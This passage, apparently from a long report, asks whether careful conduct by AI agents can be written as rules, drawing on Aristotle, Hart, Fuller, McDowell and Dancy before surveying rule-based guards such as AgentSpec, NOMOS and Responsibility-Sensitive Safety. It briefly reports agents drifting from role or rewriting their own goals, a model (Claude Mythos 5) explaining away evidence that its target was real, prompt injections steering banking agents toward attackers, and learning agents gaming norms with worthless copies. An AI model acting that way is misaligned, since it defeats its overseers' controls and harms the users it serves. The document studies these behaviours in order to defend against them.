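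Neither arrangement settles what to do when somebody else bears the risk. An engineer may reasonably accept a 1% chance of losing her own files to save an afternoon's work. But if the exports belong to another team, neither her willingness to take that chance nor the developer's is a reason to impose it on that team.

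## The argument from meaning

If the company's agent knew everything about the 400 gigabytes of exports, including who owns them, which jobs read them and what the backups contain, the argument from missing facts would no longer apply. According to the argument from meaning, there would still be no finite set of rules that gave the right verdict in every case, because "careful" covers more than any list of conditions can capture. Richard Holton gives a precise form of this claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls "principled particularism". On this view, some principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Philosophers and lawyers have reached similar views through at least four arguments, which do not all support the same conclusion about machines.

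### Equity and the lead ruler

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that every law is general, but argues that on some subjects no general statement is correct. Legislators therefore settle for what is usually true, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. He attributes the error to "the nature of the thing" rather than to the law or the legislator. When a law handles a case badly, he thinks judges should decide as the legislator would have done if present. He calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the shape of a stone.

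He still thinks a law that is right for the most part is worth having, with equity dealing with the cases it gets wrong. This supports the modest version of the thesis, but not the strong one.

Aristotle's test for correcting a law can also be used against him. The judge asks what the legislator "would have put into his law if he had known", which assumes that the legislator could have written the exception once he knew about the case. A drafter could then add each correction to the next edition of the law. On this reading, the list of exceptions is always incomplete because nobody can foresee every case, and the meaning of the words has little to do with it. Aristotle would presumably answer that the next edition will also get some cases wrong, but he asserts this about practical affairs without proving it.

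The lead ruler is a poor illustration of the view that nobody can prepare for prudence in advance, because a builder makes the ruler before he sees the stone. Like a reviewing model with frozen weights, it is made beforehand, but someone still has to apply it to each case.

### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is debatable whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought general words must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with them, but also have a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge cannot decide these cases from the words alone and has to consider what the rule ought to cover.

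A drafter could try to remove the penumbra by defining "vehicle" more precisely. Hart later argued that this can never fully succeed, using an idea that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that open texture is the permanent possibility of vagueness, rather than vagueness itself, since an unexpected case can make even a precise term vague. He borrows J. L. Austin's example of a bird that meets every known criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes, so that nobody would know what to call it.

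Similarly, the company's engineers might define a backup as a second copy on a different machine. The company then buys a storage system that splits each file into fragments across ten machines and can rebuild the file from any six of them. It is unclear whether such a file has a second copy, and the engineers had no reason to consider the question when they wrote the definition.

Norms of prudence are vague even when nothing unforeseen happens. Schauer lists the duty to drive at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed among legal phrases that may have no clear instances. That seems too strong, because driving past a school at 150 miles per hour is imprudent on any reading, and so is publishing the company's passwords. But whether a deletion is prudent can be unclear even when everybody agrees on the facts, for instance if the files are irreplaceable and nobody can think of a use for them.

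Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot settle everything beforehand. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo's comparison of legal theory with the training of AI systems, quotes them as "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The second would remain even if lawmakers could foresee every case. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful may never have considered whether peace matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Similarly, the company may never have decided how much an unused archive matters compared with an hour when customers cannot place orders.

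Courts can fill such gaps case by case, as in the unheated apartment example. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, suggests filling some of them in advance for AI models. A language model would generate examples of a principle in different circumstances, and people would mark those that match what they mean by it. This would compile a norm from cases instead of definitions. Caputo acknowledges that a model may mostly produce examples near the core of a word's meaning, whereas people need the most help with borderline cases.

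### Fuller on purpose

Hart's critic Lon Fuller denied that words settle even the core cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked whether the park rule would keep out a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He thought an ordinary car was an easy case only because keeping it out makes sense whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or safety.

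Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger has slept, but Fuller implies that a judge could release him and fine the other man without being unfaithful to the law.

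If Fuller is right, a program that compares an agent's command with the wording of a rule is not applying the rule, even when it gives the correct answer. Schauer thinks Fuller's own examples count against this. The truck is a hard case only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule applied, so the words must mean something before anyone asks about their purpose. The station law is also clear, since the passenger was asleep, but following it leads to a bad result. Schauer concludes that Fuller shows that following a rule's wording can lead to bad results, not that the wording settles nothing.

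### Virtue without a code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that nobody can codify what a good person knows. A kind person reliably notices what a situation requires. This takes more than being gentle with people's feelings, because sometimes another person's right matters more, even if respecting it will upset a friend. Kindness therefore requires a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, a sense of everything else that might matter. If people could write this knowledge down, they could deduce each right decision from a general principle and the facts. McDowell finds that implausible for any "reasonably adult moral outlook". However subtle the code, he writes, cases would "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would strike its author as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind.

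A careful engineer resembles McDowell's example of a kind person. She may know fifty facts about a server and see that the one she should act on is a note from the auditors. McDowell calls this the perception of salience, and he denies that a general ranking of concerns, set in advance, could replace it.

He gives less argument for this denial than one might expect. He appeals to Aristotle and to what an unprejudiced reader will find plausible, then spends most of his effort on the objection that judgments cannot be rational or consistent if they follow no statable principle. Someone can accept his portrait of the kind person and still doubt that her knowledge cannot be codified. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, point out that people can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar has rules.

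McDowell also says explicitly that people learn this ability. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and says a little about why, and the pupil goes on to handle new ones. McDowell thinks it would be even harder to explain how the pupil could guess a universal formula from so little. He attributes the pupil's success to "common human nature and shared forms of life". A language model has neither, although it learns from an enormous amount of text by people who have both. His argument therefore leaves open whether a machine could learn the ability from examples (see the section on learned action critics).

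It does make such a machine harder to check. When two people disagree about a hard case and run out of arguments, one of them may be left saying "You simply aren't seeing it". McDowell thinks that person may still be right. But if a reviewer blocks a deletion and can give no reason that settles the matter, the company cannot easily tell whether the reviewer has noticed something the engineers missed or made a mistake.

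### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, is more hostile to principles than McDowell is. In *Moral Particularism*, an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he calls moral principles at best "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, part of the motivation is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true principles throughout history without reaching wide agreement.

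Dancy's main argument rests on holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. A remark's humour is usually a reason to make it, and a stronger one if the mood is too sombre, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. If nobody has changed a file on the company's server for fourteen months, that is usually a reason to delete it. But if the file is a financial record, the lack of changes makes it better evidence and so counts against deletion.

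McKeever and Ridge reply that holism is compatible with principles. Anyone who can say when a feature counts for an act and when it counts against it can write that down, as in "Age counts in favour of deleting a file, but against deleting a financial record." They read Kant as a holist of this kind, since he arguably thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy answers that holism would make any such principles "cosmic accidents". A company can still use a rule that gives the right verdicts by accident, though this might trouble a philosopher who wants principles to explain why acts are right.

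Some reasons may always count in the same direction. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues that it is hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, examines a weaker particularism on which some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others cannot. If exposing customers to theft always counts against an action, rule authors can start from that, although they still have to weigh it against everything else.

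McKeever and Ridge also argue that good judgment depends on principles. A person of practical wisdom reliably gets new cases right, and they think this is possible only if a finite number of considerations matter and a finite number of conditions change the effect of those considerations in regular ways. This is a serious problem for defenders of the thesis, who want a reviewer they can trust with cases nobody has listed. If such a reviewer is reliable, its verdicts probably follow a pattern, which somebody might extract and store.

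Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge credit people with too much wisdom. Moral judgment may be a skill that works in a wide range of circumstances but fails in completely new ones, and such a skill would not require a complete set of principles. A defender of the thesis can also accept that there is a pattern but doubt that anyone could state it.

Pekka Väyrynen thinks that hedged principles, which allow for exceptions without listing them all, are enough to explain moral knowledge. In Holton's version, "lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", i.e. no other principle supersedes this one on the facts. A company could similarly write "Block a deletion without a backup, if that's it." A reviewer would then know to check for a backup and to count the lack of one in favor of blocking but, as with a catch-all clause about other circumstances, would have to use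 judgment for the rest.

### The case for rules that misfire

Even if no set of rules can capture prudence, following rules may be better than judging every case on its merits. Brad Hooker argues that people can cooperate only if they can predict what others will do, and that someone who rejects moral rules is less predictable. Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if the principles on Hooker's side contain hedges and need judgment to apply, his side must show that this mixture is more predictable than judgment alone. A blunt rule has a clearer advantage. An engineer who knows that agents never delete anything outside the temporary directory can leave her files elsewhere overnight without wondering how a reviewer might assess them.

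Principles may also prevent special pleading, in which people sincerely interpret their duties to suit themselves. A principle adopted before the temptation arose is harder to bend. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. Looking again may not help a decision-maker who already has the evidence and explains it away, as Claude Mythos 5 did with the signs that its target was real.

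Particularists object that people who rely on principles become inflexible and force complicated situations into familiar categories. But research comparing rules with expert judgment in other fields often favours the rules. Much of this research concerns predictions, such as a patient's diagnosis, that researchers can check against a known result. Prudence is harder to score because a careful act can turn out badly.

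In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer defends rules because they limit decision-makers' power, not because they are accurate. In his 2008 article he argues that we must sometimes accept a bad result if we refuse to let judges, officials or police officers depart from a rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted such a result in *United States v. Locke* (1985), when it enforced a deadline of "prior to December 31" despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. Schauer also gives the example of a driver who arrives with a family and a picnic, sees the "No Vehicles in the Park" sign and turns around. Rules often guide people this way, without anyone debating their purpose.

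On this defence, rules that sometimes misfire are still worth following if whoever would correct them would make worse mistakes. Whether that is so depends on who would be correcting the rules and how much harm the misfires do, as at Pokora's crossing. A company might reasonably let a senior engineer override the rule about deletions but not let its agent do so, even if both can see that the rule makes no sense in a particular case.

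### Does the regress prove too much?

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that rules cannot supply the ability to apply them. To use a rule, a person has to decide whether the case falls under it. If she consults a second rule to decide that, she has to work out how to apply the second rule, and so on, so at some point she must judge without a rule. Kant thought people could improve this ability by practice but could not acquire it from instruction. He observed that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still blunder in using them.

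Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated the problem with a pupil whose teacher tells him to keep adding 2. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, believing he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both what the teacher meant and how the pupil continued. A further rule explaining "add 2" would not guarantee agreement, because he could interpret that rule differently too. McDowell concludes that people continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what, and that nothing in the rule itself guarantees that they will.

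If this reasoning showed that nobody can compile "be careful", it would show the same about "add 2" and "no more than 55 miles per hour". A police officer enforcing the speed limit has to judge whether the radar reading belongs to this car and whether the sign covers this stretch of road. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if the reasoning held, particularism would be true wherever people apply concepts, and would no longer identify anything distinctive about morality. Speed limits work well as constraints fixed in advance, so the regress alone cannot show that prudence norms would not.

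A better way to distinguish the two norms is by how often people disagree when they know the facts and understand the words. McDowell notes that there are no hard cases in mathematics, although it too depends on shared judgment. Speed limits produce a few hard cases and prudence norms produce many. This difference is one of degree and depends on the community. Where people already agree about what a vague phrase forbids, as in Kaplow's "vulgar behavior" example, the phrase can be nearly as definite as a number.

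A computer can enforce a speed limit without interpreting the number 55. It compares two quantities because engineers built it to, and they test whether it does what they meant. No finite series of tests can rule out a surprise like the pupil's 1004, but engineers accept that risk with every program. A language model that reviews an agent's actions is similar. Its developers can add instructions about how to read its instructions, but eventually its verdict depends on how training has shaped its responses.

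### Short lists and learnable patterns

A machine may be able to compute a norm that nobody can write as a short list. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no facts bear on a deletion, and that the deletion is prudent exactly when an odd number of them are true. No real norm works like this, but it is an extreme case of Dancy's holism, because changing any one fact can make the deletion either prudent or imprudent, depending on the other nineteen. A list of the combinations that permit deletion would need 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries, and every entry would have to include all twenty facts. A program could reach the right verdict by counting the true facts and checking whether the total is odd.

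The length of the list depends on which terms its author may use. If she may write "an odd number", one line is enough. Someone who claims that no short list captures prudence therefore has to specify which terms are allowed. Otherwise, the single line "do what a careful engineer would do" would qualify.

The claim that no possible program could give the right verdicts is even harder to defend. If descriptions of cases have a maximum length and each has a right verdict, a giant table of verdicts like the one discussed earlier would in principle be enough. Most philosophers on both sides accept supervenience, the related idea that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. They generally agree that the enormous function this implies is not a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

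The existence of such a program does not mean that anyone can find it, and some things a program can compute are hard to learn from examples. For instance, the usual methods for training neural networks can fail to learn a rule that depends on whether an odd number of certain facts are true, if those few facts are not identified in advance and are mixed with a great many irrelevant ones. Only experiments can therefore show whether prudence is learnable; the arguments from equity, uncodifiability and particularism cannot settle it. Aristotle's judge and McDowell's kind person both reach right verdicts, which could in principle serve as examples for a machine. Open texture, too, is mainly a problem for lists. A definition of "backup" cannot settle the case of the scattered fragments, but a reader who knows why the company wants backups probably can.

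Hart's indeterminacy of aim is also a problem for learning, because there may be no right verdict to learn. If the company has never decided how to weigh an unused archive against an hour of lost orders, a trained model will still return an answer, but the answer will come from its training, not from a decision by the company. Waiting until the agent proposes the deletion may let a reviewer see exactly what is at stake, but somebody with authority over the archive and the orders still has to choose which to lose.

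## Rule lists

Once a company has decided how much an old archive matters compared with an hour of lost orders, it can write that decision into a rule. The program surrounding the agent checks each tool call against such rules before executing it, without using the agent's model.

### From command names to recorded facts

The simplest lists contain only names. An allow list permits the tools or commands on it and blocks everything else, while a deny list does the reverse. If the author forgets something, an allow list produces a false denial and a deny list produces a missed danger. Suppose the company puts `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, on a deny list. The agent can still delete the exports with `find /exports -delete`, because `find`, which people mostly use for searching, also has a delete option.

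Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code also accept rules that match the beginning of a command, so a user can permanently approve every command that starts with `git status`. These rules are convenient, but the dangerous part of a command may come at the end, as with `find`, and users may approve broader prefixes than they need (see the section on reviewing plans before they run).

More precise rules check a tool call's arguments, the values the agent passes to the tool. In *Progent* (2025), each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls whose arguments meet certain conditions, and can specify what to do instead of a blocked call. The company could let its agent delete any directory whose path begins with `/cache/` and refer all other deletions to an engineer.

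All these rules depend only on what the agent typed. "Deny unless a backup is verified" requires a program that can look something up or remember it, and some newer systems do this. *Sapien* (2026) describes rules that cover whole sequences of tool calls and can compare values between steps. The company could then allow a deletion only after a successful backup test of the same directory. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the checks into the operating system. A check on tool calls may miss a command hidden in a script that the agent wrote earlier, but the operating system still has to run that command. One of *ActPlane*'s rules stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have run and passed.

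Even these systems collect only the facts that a rule's author thought to ask for.

### AgentSpec step by step

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (a list of conditions) and an enforcement (what happens if all the conditions hold). One of their examples concerns an agent that can move money:

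```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The model proposes a transfer, which matches the trigger. AgentSpec then runs `is_to_family_member`, a short function that returns true or false. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds only if the recipient is not a verified relative. In that case, AgentSpec pauses the transfer until the user approves it. Other rules can stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider its plan.

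This rule protects the user if the agent picks the wrong Bob, such as a new colleague. But it would also let the agent send the user's entire savings to the right Bob, because it doesn't check the amount. Anyone could add a limit, but only if they foresaw the need for one.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. One rule stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything missing from a list of things that may get wet, so it could water a houseplant but not a laptop. The robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category without the rules and none with them. The rules lowered its success at safe tasks only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers also gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of the programs it tried to run, and the researchers inspected these and let through 58 that they found harmless.

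The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, so the results show that rules can catch dangers their writers have read about. That is useful, but easier than catching unfamiliar ones. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the robot's rules from a few examples, about 96% of what the rules flagged was dangerous, but they missed 29% of the dangers.

Some failures also involve no command that would reveal them. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) applied three default AgentSpec rules to recordings of agents that had drifted from their role or rewritten their own goals. The rules cover destructive deletions, data uploads and access to system files, but an agent can drift from its role or rewrite its goals without deleting or uploading anything.

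### Translating a written policy

Many companies already have policies in ordinary language, and several research groups now use language models to turn them into guard code before deployment. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) does this with the customer service policies of an airline and a retailer from a standard set of tests. A model reads each clause and proposes rules of the form "block when this condition holds", choosing the conditions from a vocabulary that people prepared. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that most runs agree on. An ordinary program also checks whether each rule can work with the available tools.

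This last check was necessary. The airline's policy produced 79 candidate rules, of which 10 survived. Most of the others were duplicates from the repeated runs, but 29 of the 79 were defective, and the program repaired or rejected them. The retailer's policy produced 53 candidates and 5 final rules. Under that policy, agents had to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that authenticate customers, which would have kept agents from helping anyone if the company had enforced it as written.

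This check could not detect an error in a rule derived from a telecom policy. The policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rules over recordings of successful conversations, where the faulty rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

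Other systems use more elaborate methods. According to Yu and colleagues, ToolGuard rewrites its guard code until it passes tests based on model-generated examples, and VeriGuard proves that each piece of code satisfies a formal contract. Such a proof does not show that the contract matches the policy, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can check this match directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that enforcement cannot recover a condition that the rule's author left out.

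Even so, the translated rules prevented most violations. The share of the airline agent's bookings, cancellations and other changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% without the rules to 2.6% with them. The retail agent's share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate, handwritten list of 16 clauses for the airline and 11 for the retailer, so the figures do not cover every sentence of either policy. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 concerned two clauses that the translation had left out, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the rules.

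A refusal is also more useful if it comes with a reason. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested it with five models. The models made at least 33 calls that violated the policy without the guard, and none with it. Four of the five models completed more tasks when the refusal included the broken rule and a hint than when it came without explanation.

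### What fixed checks do well

Fixed checks are fast. AgentSpec adds milliseconds to an action, and the rules that Yu and colleagues compiled take microseconds. When Yu and colleagues instead had a language model read the conversation before every change, their simulations took 74% longer.

Rules also give the same verdict on the same facts every time, and for some clauses this matters more than good judgment. Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to give a second opinion on 160 of the agents' actions. Where it disagreed with their handwritten checker, they checked the records and found that the model had got plain facts wrong in 30 of 77 cases. For instance, it had refused four cancellations because it wrongly placed bookings made 23 hours earlier outside a 24-hour window, a mistake that a program subtracting one time from another does not make.

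An administrator can read the rules and trace each refusal to one of them. In Yu and colleagues' system, every rule includes the policy sentence it came from, which let them attribute the remaining violations to particular missing clauses. If a trained reviewer misses the same violations, its developers have no list of rules to check for the gap.

Rules are also hard to bypass through persuasion. The reminder that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 about which systems were in scope lost much of its effect within three turns, whereas a check in a separate program does not weaken over time. Yu and colleagues' rules use only facts from the tools' results and the user's own messages, and ignore anything the agent claims. If the agent reads a malicious document and wrongly concludes that the user has approved a payment, the rules still block the payment. In 288 banking tests with hidden instructions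 of this sort, no money reached the attacker's account, though in eight of them the agent sent a payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.

The same rigidity causes false denials. One banking rule permits payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The rule blocked both the attacker's account and the legitimate one, because both came from a document. In tests with the workplace messaging program Slack, a stricter version of one rule reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 57% to 14%.

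### How much of a policy survives

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much of a policy fixed checks can enforce. It reviews 80 sets of tests for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% stated no requirements, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The paper then examines three policies that were specific enough to check.

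| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 |

The total is 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other 33 concerned the agent's tone, the ban on making things up, the order of its questions, and common sense. One requirement, for example, forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could instead block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but it would deny compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back".

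This 74% is a share of requirements that someone had already written as rules. The researchers used a language model to produce the medical policy and asked it for verifiable rules. They left general goals out of the count, which would have excluded a norm such as "Do nothing a careful engineer would refuse to do."

Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. In 64 popular software projects they found 1,361 policies, of which 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or style. Of the other 1,127, 26% contained everything a program would need to enforce them. Enforcing another 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9% depended on the current task, as in "do not update dependencies without approval".

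Zheng and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of rules can cover only the self-contained 26%. That is true of rules written from the text alone, but somebody can usually find out which command runs the tests before the agent proposes anything. By these figures, a person who knew the project could compile up to 75% of all its policies, compared with 22% for a person who had only read the file. Most of the difficulty is therefore a reason to write rules separately for each project, as banks do for each trust, and only the 9% clearly has to wait for the task. In Zheng and colleagues' system, the agent writes the rules after reading the project. It can add to the restrictions set by people above it but cannot loosen them.

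Translating more of a policy into code does not always help. Hong and colleagues had hand-coded 23 rules from a medical policy, which had 88 before the researchers set some aside as out of scope. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate more of the same policy, then replayed recordings of agents at work. The resulting rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a patient's record, even when nobody was trying to mislead it. The agents may have been breaking the policy constantly, or the rules may have been too strict. We can't tell which, because the study measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether the agents could still do their work. Mondl and colleagues do warn that developers switch protection off entirely when it gets in the way too often.

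*Sapien* lets rule writers use plain English for a condition that can't be translated into exact terms, while the rest of the rule stays exact. When the agent acts, a language model decides whether the condition holds. The rule then contains a small standard, much as Gardner recommended for law.

### The person on the floor

When a rule gives the wrong result, the people who wrote it usually add an exception, but the exception can give the wrong result too. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users are supposed to agree on the robot's rules, which they write in a simple language with "when", "then" and "unless".

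One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. People may not want strangers summoned to their home because they slipped, so an exception forbids the call during those four minutes unless the person assents. This respects the person's autonomy, but an unconscious person can't assent, so the exception also forbids the call when it matters most.

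Automated tools found this problem before anyone built the rule into a robot. They also found that the ban on calling could conflict with another rule requiring a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The repaired version forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent, and only for one minute. To follow it, the robot needs the added ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether anybody has responded.

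The tools could detect the first fault because somebody had specified that the robot must be able to get help for a person who needs it. They compare a rule with a stated purpose and cannot supply a missing one. The repaired rule still leaves hard cases. A person with a head injury may be awake, confused and insistent that nothing is wrong. After the first minute, the rule neither requires the robot to call for help nor forbids it. A careful nurse would consider how the person fell, what they are saying and whether they are bleeding.

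This is some evidence for the thesis, though it also shows rule-writing at its best, since Calinescu and colleagues caught a dangerous mistake on paper. They admit that it is hard to tell when a set of exceptions is complete, and cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that people often have to write an agent's norms by hand, and that finding the reasons that suspend a norm, or bring it back into force, may be even harder. Agents that learn by trial and error can also learn to game norms, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. If the company's rule allowed deletion whenever a second copy existed, such an agent might learn to make a worthless copy first.

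Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) go further in *PAVE* and argue that writing more rules does not help. They ask whether a self-driving car should run a red light to escape a fire, and think the difficulty lies in how an agent weighs a rule against its situation. Their simulated agents may break a rule only if a language model judges that this is necessary, proportionate and the only way out. But a rule author could add an exception for fires in one line. The more general test, which is a standard rather than a rule, is useful for emergencies that nobody listed.

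### A formula for careful driving

The most serious attempt to compile a prudence norm for machines is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model for self-driving cars developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the model as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in negligence law. It starts from five common-sense rules for drivers, which are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on the right of way, to be careful where visibility is poor, and to avoid an accident whenever this would not cause another. Two of the rules still contain the words "recklessly" and "careful", so the main task is to replace such words with numbers.

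For the first rule, the model calculates how far behind another car it is safe to drive. It assumes a bad but reasonable case in which the front car suddenly brakes hard and the rear car speeds up for a moment before it reacts. The smallest safe distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣ·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρ*·*a*)² / (2·*b*ᵣ) − *v*_f² / (2·*b*_f),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most *a*, and afterwards it brakes by at least *b*ᵣ. The front car brakes by at most *b*_f.

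Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers about 15.4 metres before it responds and reaches 31.5 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the rear car has to start about 83 metres behind to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 6 m/s², 42 metres is enough.

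| Rear car brakes by at least | Front car brakes by at most | Safe distance | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 s |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 139 m | 4.6 s |

Britain's Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads in good conditions, which is 60 metres at this speed. The formula makes the car either more cautious or less cautious than that advice, depending on one assumption about braking.

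Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake by at least *b*ᵣ after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal verification of the model, including the case of two cars driving towards each other.

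A proof has a large advantage over road testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show by driving alone that a car causes less than one death in a billion hours, and would need to start again whenever it changed the software.

The formula is exact, but choosing its parameters still requires judgment about what is careful. The car's sensors measure the two speeds, and somebody has to choose the other four numbers. A car cannot measure how hard the one in front is able to brake. If the designers assume no limit, as in the last row of the table, their car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. If the designers assume gentle braking, the car follows closely, and the proof fails when a driver ahead brakes harder than that. The researchers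 describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and think regulators should set the values. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that such models should make but does not prescribe the numbers.

This is still progress in compiling the norm. Hand's formula requires a new estimate of probability and harm for every barge, whereas regulators could choose the four driving parameters once and use them for millions of cars. They could also choose separate values for wet or icy roads, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest, though the car would then have to recognise ice. Following distance is easier to compile because physics determines most of the answer and the same situation occurs constantly. The company's deletions lack these advantages. An engineer could write an exact formula for the value of a directory, but she could not use physics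 to work out the inputs.

### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for self-driving vehicles but does not specify a following distance or braking rate. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the existing test for careless driving, which is whether somebody drove worse than a competent and careful driver would have.

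In June 2025, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. At the time, the government planned for the act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

British officials decide whether to authorise a type of vehicle, and the act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform against the principles. The standard does not require anyone to judge each manoeuvre as the car proposes it. On the road, the car relies on whatever its makers have built in, which could include the safe-distance formula. If it did, officials would have to decide whether a careful and competent driver would leave 83 metres or 42.

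## Learned action critics

Whoever writes a rule has to name the facts that matter, as the designers of the safe-distance formula did. Developers can instead collect examples of good and bad actions and train a model, called an action critic, to tell them apart. The critic usually estimates how likely a proposed action is to lead to failure, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Nobody has to write down what makes an action careless, so a critic might handle cases that no short list of rules covers.

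### Scoring the chance of failure

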